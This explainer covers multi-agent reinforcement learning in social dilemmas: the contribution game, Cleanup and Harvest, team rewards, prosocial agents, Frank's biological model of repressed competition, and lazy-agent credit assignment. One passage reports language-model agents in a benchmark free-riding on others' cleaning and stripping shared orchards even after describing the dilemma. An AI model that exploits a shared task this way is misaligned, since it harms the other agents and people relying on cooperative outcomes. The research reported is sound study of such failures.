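# Shared team rewards and inequity aversion in multi-agent reinforcement learning

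## What a sequential social dilemma is, and how learners fall into one

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in one environment. Each agent receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. Sometimes one agent can gain at the expense of the rest, by taking freely from a common stock or leaving burdensome shared work to others. If every agent learns to do this, the stock runs out or the work stops, and the whole group ends up with little reward.

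Designers can respond directly by changing the rewards from which the agents learn. They can give all agents a single team reward, make each agent share part of its reward with the others, or penalise an agent for receiving more or less than the others. The last design is called inequity aversion, a term from behavioural economics. All three suppress competition among learners, a little like the mechanisms in living groups that biologists call repression of competition.

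### Agents, policies and Markov games

The standard model of a shared environment is the Markov game. At each step, every agent chooses an action, and the current state and the agents' actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its individual reward, the amount the environment gives to that agent alone. In the games relevant here, an agent sees only a window of the map around itself. It also starts without knowing the rules and must explore to discover them, as Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*.

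An agent's policy gives the probability of each available action, given what the agent has observed. Learning changes the policy to increase the discounted sum of future rewards, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

The simplest arrangement is independent learning. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) gave each agent its own learning algorithm, trained on its own observations and rewards, which treated the other agents as part of the environment. No agent reasons about how the others are learning, so their learning appears to it only as changes in the environment. A policy that once earned reward may stop doing so after the other agents change theirs.

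Unless a designer changes it, the training reward (the signal an agent learns from) consists only of the agent's individual reward. Such agents are "selfish" only in the sense that their learning rule contains no term for other agents' rewards.

### A contribution game for five players

Five players each hold 1 unit, which they may keep or put into a common pot. The pot triples, and all five players share it equally, whether or not they gave. A player who gives 1 unit adds 3 to the pot and gets 0.6 back, a net loss of 0.4, while the other four gain 0.6 each.

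| Other players who give | Payoff from giving | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

In every row, keeping earns a player 0.4 more than giving. Yet each player ends with 3 if all five give and only 1 if nobody does. A player that learns by trial and error soon discovers the 0.4 advantage, because it only has to compare its own two actions. It can't discover the difference between 1 and 3 this way, because that difference depends on all five players changing their actions together.

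### The definition

In a game that lasts hundreds of steps, no single action, such as turning left, walking or picking up an apple, amounts to giving or keeping. Leibo and colleagues therefore argued in 2017 that cooperation is a property of policies, and they sorted policies by a measured behaviour, such as how often an agent fires a beam at its rival. Their definition covered two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) extended it to N players in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, and most later work uses their version.

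Take one set of cooperating policies and one set of defecting policies. Write C(k) for what a player earns by cooperating when k of the others cooperate, and D(k) for what it earns by defecting. (The original paper's index sometimes counts all cooperators and sometimes only the others; counting the others throughout avoids the ambiguity.) The game is a sequential social dilemma when three conditions hold:

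1. Everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting: C(N−1) > D(0).
2. Everyone cooperating beats being the lone cooperator: C(N−1) > C(0).
3. Defection tempts the individual through fear, greed or both. Fear means D(k) > C(k) when k is small: if few others cooperate, it is better not to be exploited. Greed means D(k) > C(k) when k is large: if most others cooperate, it pays to exploit them.

The contribution game clearly meets the conditions for a social dilemma. Each player receives 3 if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does, while a lone contributor receives 0.6. Keeping gives a higher payoff than contributing whatever the others do, so both fear and greed are present.

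Two classic two-player games show why fear and greed deserve separate names. Stag Hunt, with the payoffs Leibo and colleagues used in 2017, has fear without greed. Mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and exploiting a cooperator gives only 3, so neither player gains by abandoning mutual cooperation. But a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too, which gives 1 instead of 0. Chicken has greed without fear. Exploiting a cooperator gives 4, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation, but mutual defection gives 0, less than the 1 an exploited cooperator gets, so the stable outcome is one cooperator and one defector.

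A plot of C(k) and D(k) against k is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. For the contribution game, it consists of two parallel rising lines, 0.4 apart, and the table above lists the same values. The diagram also shows how many players must cooperate before cooperators do better than they would if everybody defected. In the contribution game, two are enough, and they get 1.2 each. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls this smallest group the minimum viable coalition and notes that a larger one generally requires more coordination.

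Hughes and colleagues also define a dilemma as intertemporal if defection gives the best return over any sufficiently short stretch of play. Both standard test games fit this definition, but the contribution game does not, because everything in it happens at once.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Cleanup is a public goods game, in which players must give up some of their own reward to provide something they all share. Players move around a grid and earn 1 for each apple they eat. The apples grow in a field fed by a separate river, and waste enters the river with probability 0.5 at every step. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and they stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Each episode starts just past that point, so nobody can earn anything until somebody leaves the field to clean the river, which earns no reward.

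Harvest is a commons game, in which players are tempted to use up a resource that already exists. Apples are again worth 1, and an eaten apple regrows only if others remain nearby. The chance of regrowth per step is 0.05 with three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and 0 with none. If the neighbouring apples are not eaten, a gap in a dense patch takes 20 steps to refill on average, and a gap beside a single apple takes 200. A bare patch stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps.

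In both games, each player also has a beam that penalizes any player it hits. The sender loses 1 reward and the target loses 50, so one hit cancels the value of 51 apples between them. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still uses these penalties in Harvest.

To test whether the games meet the definition, Hughes and colleagues first had to produce cooperators and defectors. In Cleanup, they made free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward. In Harvest, they made cooperators by barring some agents from sparse patches. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead trained cooperators on a team reward and defectors on individual rewards in *SocialJax*, a faster re-implementation of these and other games. They found greed in Cleanup, where apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and a free-rider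 then does better than the cleaners. They found fear in the open version of Harvest, where a single defector does severe damage by taking the last apple of a patch. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) also reports greed in Cleanup. A diagram of this kind describes only the policies used to make it, and other cooperators might fare differently, but the finding of greed in Cleanup is fairly secure because separate implementations agree on it.

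### What selfish learners do

Harvest descends from a game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). That game had no fines, and its beam removed the target from play for 25 steps. Selfish independent learners passed through three phases. For about 900 episodes they were clumsy, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at finding apples, and the commons collapsed. At the low point they gathered less than half of what they had gathered at the start, when they moved at random, and the last apple was gone about halfway through the episode. From around episode 1,500 the harvest recovered because the agents had learned to shoot one another out of the game, which left fewer of them gathering at any moment. *Gossip Agents* (2026) also attributes the recovery to the exclusion of rivals rather than voluntary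 restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents frequently exhausted the apples before the episode was over.

Hughes and colleagues found that their selfish baseline, the learning algorithm A3C, did not reach a good group outcome in either game in versions with fines instead of removal. Seven years later, *SocialJax* reported similar failures with a newer, widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO agents trained on their individual rewards earned a mean return of 0 in Cleanup because nobody cleaned enough for apples to grow, while those trained on a team reward earned 970. In open Harvest the figures were 67 and 420, so the same algorithm can collect many more apples in both games when trained on a team reward.

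Better reasoning may not get agents out of the trap without a change of reward. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put eight large language models into variants of the two games, in teams of five copies of one model. Each agent saw only its own score and could carry notes through five trials on the same map. In nearly every team, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on; one wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." In Harvest, every team exhausted its orchard in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchards going longest by waiting for regrowth, but they lasted longest in the second trial and ran out sooner after that. From the third trial, its agents wrote in almost all their notes that restraint brings no benefit when others strip the patches. Some of the agents tested described the dilemma correctly in writing and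 went on depleting the orchard. The test covered only three sampled configurations per game, and hidden rules about tools and apple values made both games harder than the originals.

### Why delayed harm is hard to learn from

Hughes and colleagues name two obstacles. The agents have to change their behaviour together, and each has to connect an action with a consequence that arrives much later. The second is the credit assignment problem, working out which agent's action, and at which moment, produced a reward. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1 immediately. The loss comes when the patch fails to regrow, perhaps hundreds of steps later. By then the agent and its neighbours have taken hundreds of other actions, so the evidence about any one bite is mostly noise. Discounting also shrinks the loss. With γ = 0.99, the default in the 2017 experiments, a loss 100 steps away counts for 37% of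 its size, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%.

Delay cannot be the whole explanation, though. Perolat and colleagues also trained a single agent alone on a small map, and it learned to harvest sustainably, or nearly so. A rough calculation shows how rivals change the incentive. Suppose an apple left uneaten becomes two apples fifty steps later, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. For an agent alone, waiting is worth 2 × 0.99^50, or about 1.21, which is more than the 1 it would get by eating the apple now. If five agents harvest the patch equally, each agent's expected share is only about 0.24. Waiting still benefits the group, but the agent that waits gets back less than it gave up, so an agent that learns perfectly will eat the apple.

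Cooperation is even harder to learn in Cleanup. An agent that tries cleaning has to leave the apples, earns nothing while it works, and may return to find that others have eaten what grew. If it takes three cleaners to bring back the apples, an agent that tries cleaning alone sees no benefit. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) credits Köster and colleagues with identifying two problems in groups of selfish agents, a start-up problem and a free-rider problem. Cleanup has both: no agent starts cleaning, and once one does, the others do better by staying with the apples.

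### How to score a group, and what a designer can change

The main measure of group success is the collective return, the individual rewards of all agents over an episode, added up or averaged. It does not show who got what. For that Hughes and colleagues use an equality measure based on the Gini coefficient, where Rᵢ is agent i's total reward over the episode:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

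The equality measure E is 1 when all agents earn the same, and 0.2 when one agent out of five takes everything. In the contribution game, if four agents give and one keeps, the givers earn 2.4 each and the keeper earns 3.4, so the collective return is 13 and E is 0.94. If all five keep, E is 1 but the collective return is 5. Equality therefore means little without the collective return. E is also undefined when nobody earns anything, as in selfish Cleanup, because the formula divides zero by zero. Researchers often add a sustainability measure, the average step at which agents collect their rewards, which drops when a group strips the orchard early.

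Changing the training reward does not change the rules of the game, and these measures still count only the environment's reward. Suppose one of five agents eats an apple worth 1. Under a team reward, all five receive the same training reward, either 1 each (the sum) or 0.2 each (the average). Under reward sharing, the eater keeps a fraction s and the others split the rest equally; with s = 0.6, the eater gets 0.6 and the other four get 0.1 each. An inequality penalty lowers the eater's training reward for being ahead (advantageous inequity aversion, or guilt), the other four agents' rewards for being behind (disadvantageous inequity aversion, or envy), or both, without transferring reward between agents.

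## How a common team reward removes the gain from defecting

A team reward gives all agents the same training reward, equal to the sum or the average of their individual rewards. With N agents and individual rewards R₁ to R_N, the averaged version is

T = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

The agents still have separate observations and choose their own actions. The sum of their rewards is N times the average, so using either as the team reward ranks policies in the same order and changes only the scale of the reward the learning algorithm receives. Some tasks have no individual rewards. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) uses "team reward" for any single signal that several agents jointly optimise, such as the number of goals a football team scores. In Cleanup and Harvest, the environment rewards each agent separately, and the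 designer combines these rewards.

### The incentive calculation

In the contribution game, giving 1 unit raises the group's total by 2, because the pot gains 3 and the giver gives up 1. The team reward averages this gain over the five players, so giving raises every agent's training reward by (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4, whatever the others do. Under individual rewards, giving lowered the giver's own reward by 0.4.

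If m of the five players give, every agent's training reward is 1 + 0.4m. The reward rises from 1 when nobody gives to 3 when everyone does, and each player who gives adds 0.4 regardless of what the others do. Learners that each compare only their own two actions can now raise the reward from 1 to 3.

Suppose the pot multiplies contributions by M and is split equally among N players. Giving 1 unit changes the giver's individual reward by M/N − 1, which is positive only if M is greater than N. It changes the averaged team reward by (M − 1)/N, which is positive whenever M is greater than 1. The dilemma exists when M is between 1 and N, and the team reward removes it throughout that range. If M is below 1, contributions shrink the group's total, so agents that learn from a team reward will learn to keep their units.

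The same calculation applies to the apple that is worth leaving on the tree. An agent in a group of five could eat 1 apple now or expect 0.24 apples later, and it ate the apple. Under an averaged team reward, eating the apple now adds only 0.2 to the agent's training reward, while waiting still adds 0.24, so waiting is slightly better.

The incentive to give can also become very weak. With 100 players and a pot that triples, giving adds 0.02 to a training reward that also varies with the actions of the other 99 players, so a learner may need many trials to detect the benefit.

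### Repression of competition in biology

A similar problem arises in evolution. Genes that share a genome, or bacteria that share a host, can each gain by taking more than their neighbours, even if the whole group does worse. Close relatives may evolve restraint because they carry copies of the same genes, but many cooperative groups contain distant relatives or different species. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, argued that such restraint is not enough for complex groups to evolve, and that members must also police one another by spending some of their own resources to repress competition within the group.

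Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, traces the underlying principle to the biologist Egbert Leigh. If neighbours had no way to compete, each could increase its own success only by making the whole group more productive. Fair meiosis was the first example biologists understood in these terms. Animals and plants carry most chromosomes in pairs, and the cell division that produces eggs and sperm normally gives both members of a pair an equal chance of being passed on. Neither can gain at the other's expense, so a chromosome leaves more copies only if the organism has more offspring. Some chromosomes, however, get into more than their share of the eggs or sperm, and they can spread even while carrying genes that harm the organism.

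In an interview, Reflections on Papers Past's *Revisiting Frank 1995* (2019), Frank recalls that he wanted to make the problem as simple as possible. In his starting model, each member of a group has a competitiveness z, and the group's mean is Z. The group produces 1 − Z, because effort spent on competing is lost to production, and each member takes a share in proportion to z/Z. Now suppose that something represses a fraction a of the competition. Members then divide a fraction a of the proceeds equally and compete only for the rest, so a member's fitness is

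w = [a + (1 − a)z/Z](1 − Z)

A small increase in a member's competitiveness has two effects. Its share grows, in proportion, by (1 − a)(1 − r)/z, and the group's output shrinks by r/(1 − z). Here r is the amount by which the group's mean rises when one member's competitiveness rises by 1. Biologists call r relatedness, because relatives tend to share the trait, but the quantity exists among strangers too. As Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, points out, each member makes up 1/N of the group's mean, so r equals 1/N when members are unrelated. At equilibrium the two effects cancel, which gives

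z = (1 − a)(1 − r) / [r + (1 − a)(1 − r)]

For five unrelated members, r is 1/5. The last column of the table concerns a variant of the model explained below it.

| Fraction of competition repressed (a) | Competitiveness at equilibrium (z) | Group output (1 − z) | Latent competitiveness in Frank's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 2.86 |
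| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | approaches 4 |

Output does not rise in proportion to the repression of competition. Repressing half of the competition raises output only from 0.20 to 0.33, and even at 90% the group produces less than three quarters of its maximum. A full team reward corresponds to a = 1, and intermediate values correspond to agents sharing only part of their rewards.

Frank's published formula differs from this one in its last factor, which is 1 − (1 − a)Z. In *Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion* (2011), Frank calls z latent competitiveness, of which only the fraction 1 − a gets past the policing and does damage. The expressed part, (1 − a)z, has exactly the equilibrium values in the second column, so both versions give the same group output. (Frank also includes costs to members for policing and competing. The table sets both costs to zero and treats a as fixed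 from outside.) Latent competitiveness, however, rises as policing tightens, because members put more and more effort into getting around it. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it explode at the surface. If competing has a personal cost, latent competitiveness falls again at high levels of policing, where most of the effort is wasted.

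The version with 1 − Z describes a team reward better. Pooling rewards removes an agent's private gain from stripping a patch of apples or firing its beam, though the agent can still do both. These actions still damage the group, and the agent bears its share of the damage. An agent that competes harder under a team reward therefore lowers its own training reward, so no hidden pressure to compete builds up.

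Frank also had to explain where policing comes from, since a member that polices loses vigour while its neighbours benefit. He found that policing spreads when r is less than 1 − c, where c is the fraction of its vigour that a member loses by policing fully. For five unrelated members, that loss can be as high as 80%. Unrelated groups do so badly without policing that almost any improvement is worth the loss. *The evolution of competition and policing* cites some supporting data from vespid wasps, in which policing is most intense where group members are least related.

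A designer does not need that condition, and is more like the host in Frank's account of domestication than like a policing neighbour. A host may randomise which of its symbionts, the organisms living inside it, are transmitted to new hosts, so that competing no longer improves a symbiont's chances. Frank notes that natural selection may fail to produce this randomisation, because the symbionts need time to evolve in response and the host gains nothing immediately. A designer can impose the equivalent, a common team reward, before training starts.

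### What the environment still pays

The parallel with biology is limited, because fair meiosis gives chromosomes equal chances of transmission, while a team reward changes only what the learner trains on and leaves the environment's individual rewards as they were. If four players give and one keeps, the environment still gives the keeper 3.4 and each giver 2.4, but all five train on the average, 2.6. The keeper's training reward would rise to 3.0 if it also gave, so its policy moves towards giving, even though this lowers its individual reward from 3.4 to 3.0.

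A common team reward therefore works only for agents whose training the designer controls. An agent trained elsewhere on its individual reward will still gain by defecting if it joins such a group. The original agents will also gain by defecting if they later continue learning from their individual rewards, because defecting still gives each of them 0.4 more.

Agents can also receive equal training rewards while earning very unequal incomes. Suppose that, in a game of Cleanup, two agents clean the river throughout the episode and earn 0, while three stay in the orchard and earn 100 each. All five receive an averaged team reward of 60, as they would if each had earned 60. The equality measure E is 0.6 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the training reward doesn't favour the second. If a permanent division of labour saves walking time and so yields a few more apples, the agents have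 a reason to learn it, even if the cleaners earn nothing. In Frank's model, repression means that members divide the actual proceeds fairly, whereas under a team reward they divide only the training signal. A designer who cares about how income is distributed therefore has to add something else.

### Why the stag hunt survives

Removing the gain from defecting does not remove the risk of cooperating alone. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters might earn 4 each if they hunt the stag together. A hunter who goes after hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone earns 0. If a hunter believes its partner will choose stag with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from stag and 3 from hare, so it should choose stag only if p is above 0.75.

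When each hunter receives the average of the two rewards, joint stag still gives 4 and joint hare still gives 3, but if the hunters make different choices, both receive (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. If a hunter expects its partner to choose stag with probability p, stag is worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p) and hare is worth 1.5p + 3(1 − p). Stag is therefore the better choice when p is above 0.375, half the threshold under individual rewards. A hunter that expects its partner to cooperate half the time now chooses stag instead of hare.

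Both players hunting hare is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own action. If one switches to stag, the team reward drops from 3 to 1.5. Two learners that start out pessimistic may never discover the available reward of 4, even though neither could gain at the other's expense.

In the earlier Stag Hunt, by contrast, mutual defection paid 1 each. If one agent switches to cooperation, it earns 0 and the defector earns 3, so the total rises from 2 to 3. Averaging the rewards therefore makes cooperation the better choice however confident an agent is that the other will cooperate. The effect of a team reward depends on whether one agent can raise the group's total alone. An agent can always do so in the contribution game, but in Cleanup a lone cleaner may not bring back any apples, and then a team reward gives it no immediate reason to start.

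That obstacle isn't always serious in practice, and the team-reward PPO agents in *SocialJax* overcame it. Presumably it helped that no apples are growing at the start, so an agent exploring the river gives up none. In the stag hunt, by contrast, every failed attempt at cooperation loses reward, and agents can quickly learn to avoid cooperating.

### Making a single agent prosocial

A designer may control only one of the agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether changing that agent's training reward could be enough. Their prosocial agent learns from

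(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

With α = 0 the agent is selfish, and with α = 0.5 its training reward is the averaged team reward. They considered games in which joint hunting pays h, joint foraging pays m, foraging while the other hunts pays c, and hunting alone pays g, with h > c ≥ m > g. The confidence an agent needs before it hunts is

p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

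For the stag hunt above, this equals 0.75(1 − α), which is 0.75 for a selfish agent and 0.375 for one with α = 0.5.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's α enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt. If α is high enough, one prosocial agent will hunt whatever it expects of its partner, and a selfish partner that sees this will learn to hunt out of self-interest. The prosocial agent then gets a higher reward too, because joint hunting is the best outcome for both. The α required depends on the game. When foraging yields the same reward regardless of what the partner does, as in the hare example, α must be 1, which means the agent gives its own reward no weight. At 0.5, one prosocial agent makes joint hunting more likely but cannot guarantee it.

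Their first experiment confirmed this with two learners in a single-move game. The reward was 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and the experimenters varied the loss from hunting alone. Two selfish agents often ended up foraging when that loss was large. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though some pairs still failed.

With five agents, the effect depended on who played with whom. In a star network, where one central agent plays with each of the others, a prosocial agent at the centre greatly increased the chance that the whole group would learn to hunt. When everyone played with everyone else, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

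Prosocial rewards helped least in the weak-link game. Five agents each chose an effort level from 0 to 5, and each received the lowest effort in the group times a multiplier, minus its own effort. Even when all five were prosocial and the multiplier was high, they coordinated poorly on the highest effort. This is because a team reward still discourages an agent from raising its effort alone, though less strongly than individual rewards do. If everyone is at 0 and one agent moves to 1, the lowest effort is still 0 and the average reward falls by 0.2. The average reward rises only if all five agents move together.

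Peysakhovich and Lerer then tested games with many steps, in which two agents learned from images of a 5 × 5 grid. In one, picking a young plant gave a reward of 1 to the agent that picked it, while picking a mature plant gave 2 to both agents. They called this game Harvest, but it is not the commons game of that name. In another, plants gave a reward of 1, and a stag gave 5 to each agent if both stepped on it together but injured an agent that met it alone. Each pair trained for 200,000 episodes. A single prosocial agent helped in the first game. Agents often discovered through random movement that mature plants gave more reward, and once one agent waited for plants to mature, the other easily learned to wait too.

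In the grid version of the stag hunt, making one agent prosocial helped very little. The stag moved towards the nearest agent, so an agent exploring at random usually met it before its partner arrived and was injured. Even a prosocial agent learned from these injuries to stay away. Making both agents prosocial worked better, because each then had a reason to come to the stag and spare its partner an injury. In theory, the games had the same two outcomes, one good and one bad, but the agents' chances of happening upon the good one differed greatly.

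These results apply to games where joint cooperation is the best outcome for each individual. In a social dilemma, a prosocial agent may be exploited. If one player in the contribution game learns from a team reward and the other four learn from their individual rewards, the first contributes and earns 0.6, while the others contribute nothing and earn 1.6 each. Peysakhovich and Lerer recognised this danger. They also advised against prosociality when the partner doesn't adapt, because such a partner will never learn to cooperate. They added that when an agent has only a weak influence on its partner's reward, including that reward mostly adds noise and can slow learning.

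### Learners that miss the best joint action

Even when a designer controls every agent and gives them all the same reward, independent learners may still end up with a poor result. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier showed this in 1998 with Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates what each action is worth and adjusts the estimate after every reward. As Sunehag and colleagues describe the result, two independent Q-learners failed on a problem with three actions each and no changing state. Neither could distinguish its teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment.

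The following game, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows how that can happen. Both agents receive the reward in the table.

| Own action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| B | −10 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The best joint action is for both agents to play A. At first, though, both try their actions at random, and each estimates an action's value by averaging over the other's actions. A and B each earn 0 on average and C earns 3, so both agents begin to prefer C. Once the partner mostly plays C, an agent gets about 5 from C, 4 from B and 0 from A, so it keeps preferring C. If the partner divides its play between A and C, A is the better reply only when the partner chooses it more than a third of the time. Neither agent has any reason to play A that often first, so the pair keeps earning 5 instead of 10.

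Neither agent in this game competes with the other or stands to lose from the other's success, but each has to learn about its own actions from a reward that depends on both agents. In tasks with more agents, most changes in the team reward are unrelated to what a particular agent did, and some agents become lazy. They learn to do little because the reward gives them no usable reason to act. Sunehag and colleagues also tried replacing the separate learners with one central learner that chose all the actions. This avoids confusing one agent's effects with another's, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so five agents with three actions each have 243 combinations. Even with two agents, the central learner sometimes settled on a policy in which one did all the work.

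## Noisy credit and lazy agents under a team reward

A team reward gives each agent an incentive to learn actions that help the team, but in a larger team it is harder for an agent to discover which of its actions help.

### How noise grows with the team

Suppose n agents train on the sum of their individual rewards. One of them chooses between two actions, and the better action raises the total by 1. Each agent's reward varies from trial to trial with variance 4, because of luck and because the agents are still experimenting. If these variations are independent, their variances add, so the total has variance 4n.

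The agent tries each of its two actions m times and compares the average totals. The difference between the averages has variance 8n/m. For the effect of 1 to equal two standard deviations of that difference, 8n/m must be 1/4, so m must be 32n.

| Reward the agent learns from | Variance | Standard deviation | Trials of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward alone | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| Sum over 5 agents | 20 | 4.5 | 160 |
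| Sum over 50 agents | 200 | 14.1 | 1,600 |

Averaging the rewards instead of adding them doesn't change the number of trials needed, because it shrinks the effect and the standard deviation by the same factor. Positively correlated rewards increase that number. If some maps tend to give everyone higher rewards, so that each pair of rewards has a correlation of 0.1, the agent needs 224 trials of each action in a team of 5 and 9,440 in a team of 50.

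The first row of the table applies when the action affects the agent's own reward. In Cleanup, most of the benefit of cleaning goes to other agents, so a cleaner that learns only from its own reward may detect little of that benefit, however many trials it runs. A team reward includes the benefit, but also the noise in everyone else's rewards.

### A limit that remains without noise

Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that large teams learn slowly from a team reward even when nothing is random. In their hardest case, each of n agents chooses once between an action that always gives it a reward of 1 and an action that always gives it 0. The learning algorithm receives only the average reward over all agents.

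The proof is a counting argument. With 50 agents there are 2^50 possible sets of right actions, but the average reward can take only 51 values. Eight trials can produce at most 51^8 different sequences of results, which is fewer than 2^50, so identifying every right action takes at least nine trials. With 5 agents it takes at least two. If the algorithm received the individual rewards, one trial would be enough for a team of any size, because each agent would learn whether it had chosen correctly.

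Bagnell and Ng's theorem shows that, with a team reward, learning even a near-optimal policy for n agents takes at least (0.32n − 1.39)/ln(n + 1) trials, which is roughly proportional to n. In their example of a city with 100,000 traffic lights, a learner that sees only total traffic flow might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience, although the formula itself gives a minimum of only about 2,800. With individual rewards, the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of n, provided that each agent directly affects just a few known neighbours and the agents explore enough.

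Their experiments agreed with the theory. In one, computers in a ring failed at random, more often when a neighbour had failed, and the agents had to decide which machines to reboot. With a team reward, the number of examples needed for learning grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, while with local rewards it stayed about the same, up to more than 100 agents. But Bagnell and Ng point out that learning from local rewards does not guarantee the best result for the group. In a social dilemma, agents trained on individual rewards would quickly learn to defect.

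Some team rewards are even harder to learn from. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, 2018) cites a result by Lowe and colleagues for agents that start by choosing between two actions at random. The chance that a single sample moves their policies in the right direction halves with each additional agent. This rate depends on how the reward combines the agents' actions. When individual rewards simply add up, as in the table, the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to n.

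The same problem affects teams of language models. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal, 2026) proves that a shared reward moves each agent in the right direction on average, but that random variation in the other agents' results adds noise to each update. Rewarding only the agent whose output the system selects brings back competition, because an agent can then gain by taking selections from its teammates. In a pre-registered experiment with nine agents, the agents learned faster from a signal that isolated each agent's contribution than from the shared reward.

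Giving each agent its own reward doesn't always help. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), agents that each described a region of an image passed their findings to another that wrote the report. They did slightly better with one shared reward than with rewards based on estimates of each agent's contribution. The workflow was short and had fixed roles, so there was presumably less noise to remove, and the estimates also had errors.

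### Spurious reward

A spurious reward is one an agent receives for something a teammate did out of its sight. Sunehag and colleagues built a game called Fetch in which this happens often. Two agents collect items on one side of a map and carry them to the other. The team receives 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery, but an agent sees only two squares to either side and four squares ahead. An agent turning around in an empty corner may therefore receive 5 points because its partner has just delivered an item. Its learning algorithm then raises the estimated value of turning around in that corner.

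If the partner's deliveries are unrelated to the agent's actions, these coincidences even out over many trials and are the noise calculated above. They last longer when the two agents' behaviour is linked. An agent that always waits while its partner carries an item reliably receives a reward after waiting. It can learn that waiting was useless only by doing something else at those moments.

### How an agent becomes lazy

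Sunehag and colleagues illustrate the lazy-agent problem with a two-player football team, an example from Matthew Hausknecht. The team reward is the number of goals. At first both players are poor, but one becomes the better scorer, perhaps by luck. Say it now scores from 30% of its shots, while its teammate scores from 10%. Whenever the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team's expected goals from that chance fall from 0.3 to 0.1, so the weaker player learns to pass. It then gets no shooting practice and never finds out whether it could have learned to score from 40% of its shots.

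Each update was correct given how well the players could shoot at the time. The team's mistake was never giving the weaker player a chance to practise. That player could improve only by taking bad shots for a while, and the team reward penalised every one of them. If each player were rewarded for its own goals, the weaker one would expect 0.1 from shooting and nothing from passing, so it would keep practising, but it would also keep taking shots that its teammate should have had.

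In a large team, noise alone can make an agent lazy, even without such a penalty. Better information about who did what would help that agent but not the weaker footballer, whose shots really were worse.

### Why laziness is not free-riding

A free-rider leaves work to others because the work would lower its own reward. In the contribution game, an agent trained on its individual reward has learned correctly if it keeps its unit. If it still keeps the unit when trained on a team reward, it has failed to learn to contribute, which would raise its own training reward.

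A lazy agent's interests don't conflict with the team's. Repressing competition therefore can't eliminate laziness, which persists even when all agents are trained on the same reward.

Writers on language-model teams often use "free-riding" and "laziness" interchangeably. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists "free-riding / lazy agent" as a single recurring failure, in which one agent contributes almost nothing but receives equal credit. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also calls the problem free-riding. Laziness is the more accurate name if the agents share one reward and are not individually penalized for effort. If each agent alone bears the penalty for its longer answers, the agents' interests conflict again and free-riding returns.

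### Comparing learners on the same team reward

Sunehag and colleagues compared nine designs on seven tasks for two agents, training each design ten times on each task, for 50,000 episodes. Three tasks were versions of Fetch on different maps. Three were versions of Switch, in which the agents start at opposite ends of a map and must pass each other to reach their goals. The seventh was Checkers, in which an apple earns the team 10 points if one agent eats it and 1 if the other does.

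Every design learned from the same team reward. Some used independent learners, some used a central learner that chose both agents' actions, and the rest used value decomposition, which learns to split the predicted team reward into one part for each agent. Designs with value decomposition did much better than plain central or independent learners, whatever other features the experimenters added. A central learner with value decomposition performed between these two groups.

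The plain central learner gets no spurious rewards from an unseen teammate, but it could also leave one agent idle, so removing spurious rewards is not enough to prevent laziness.

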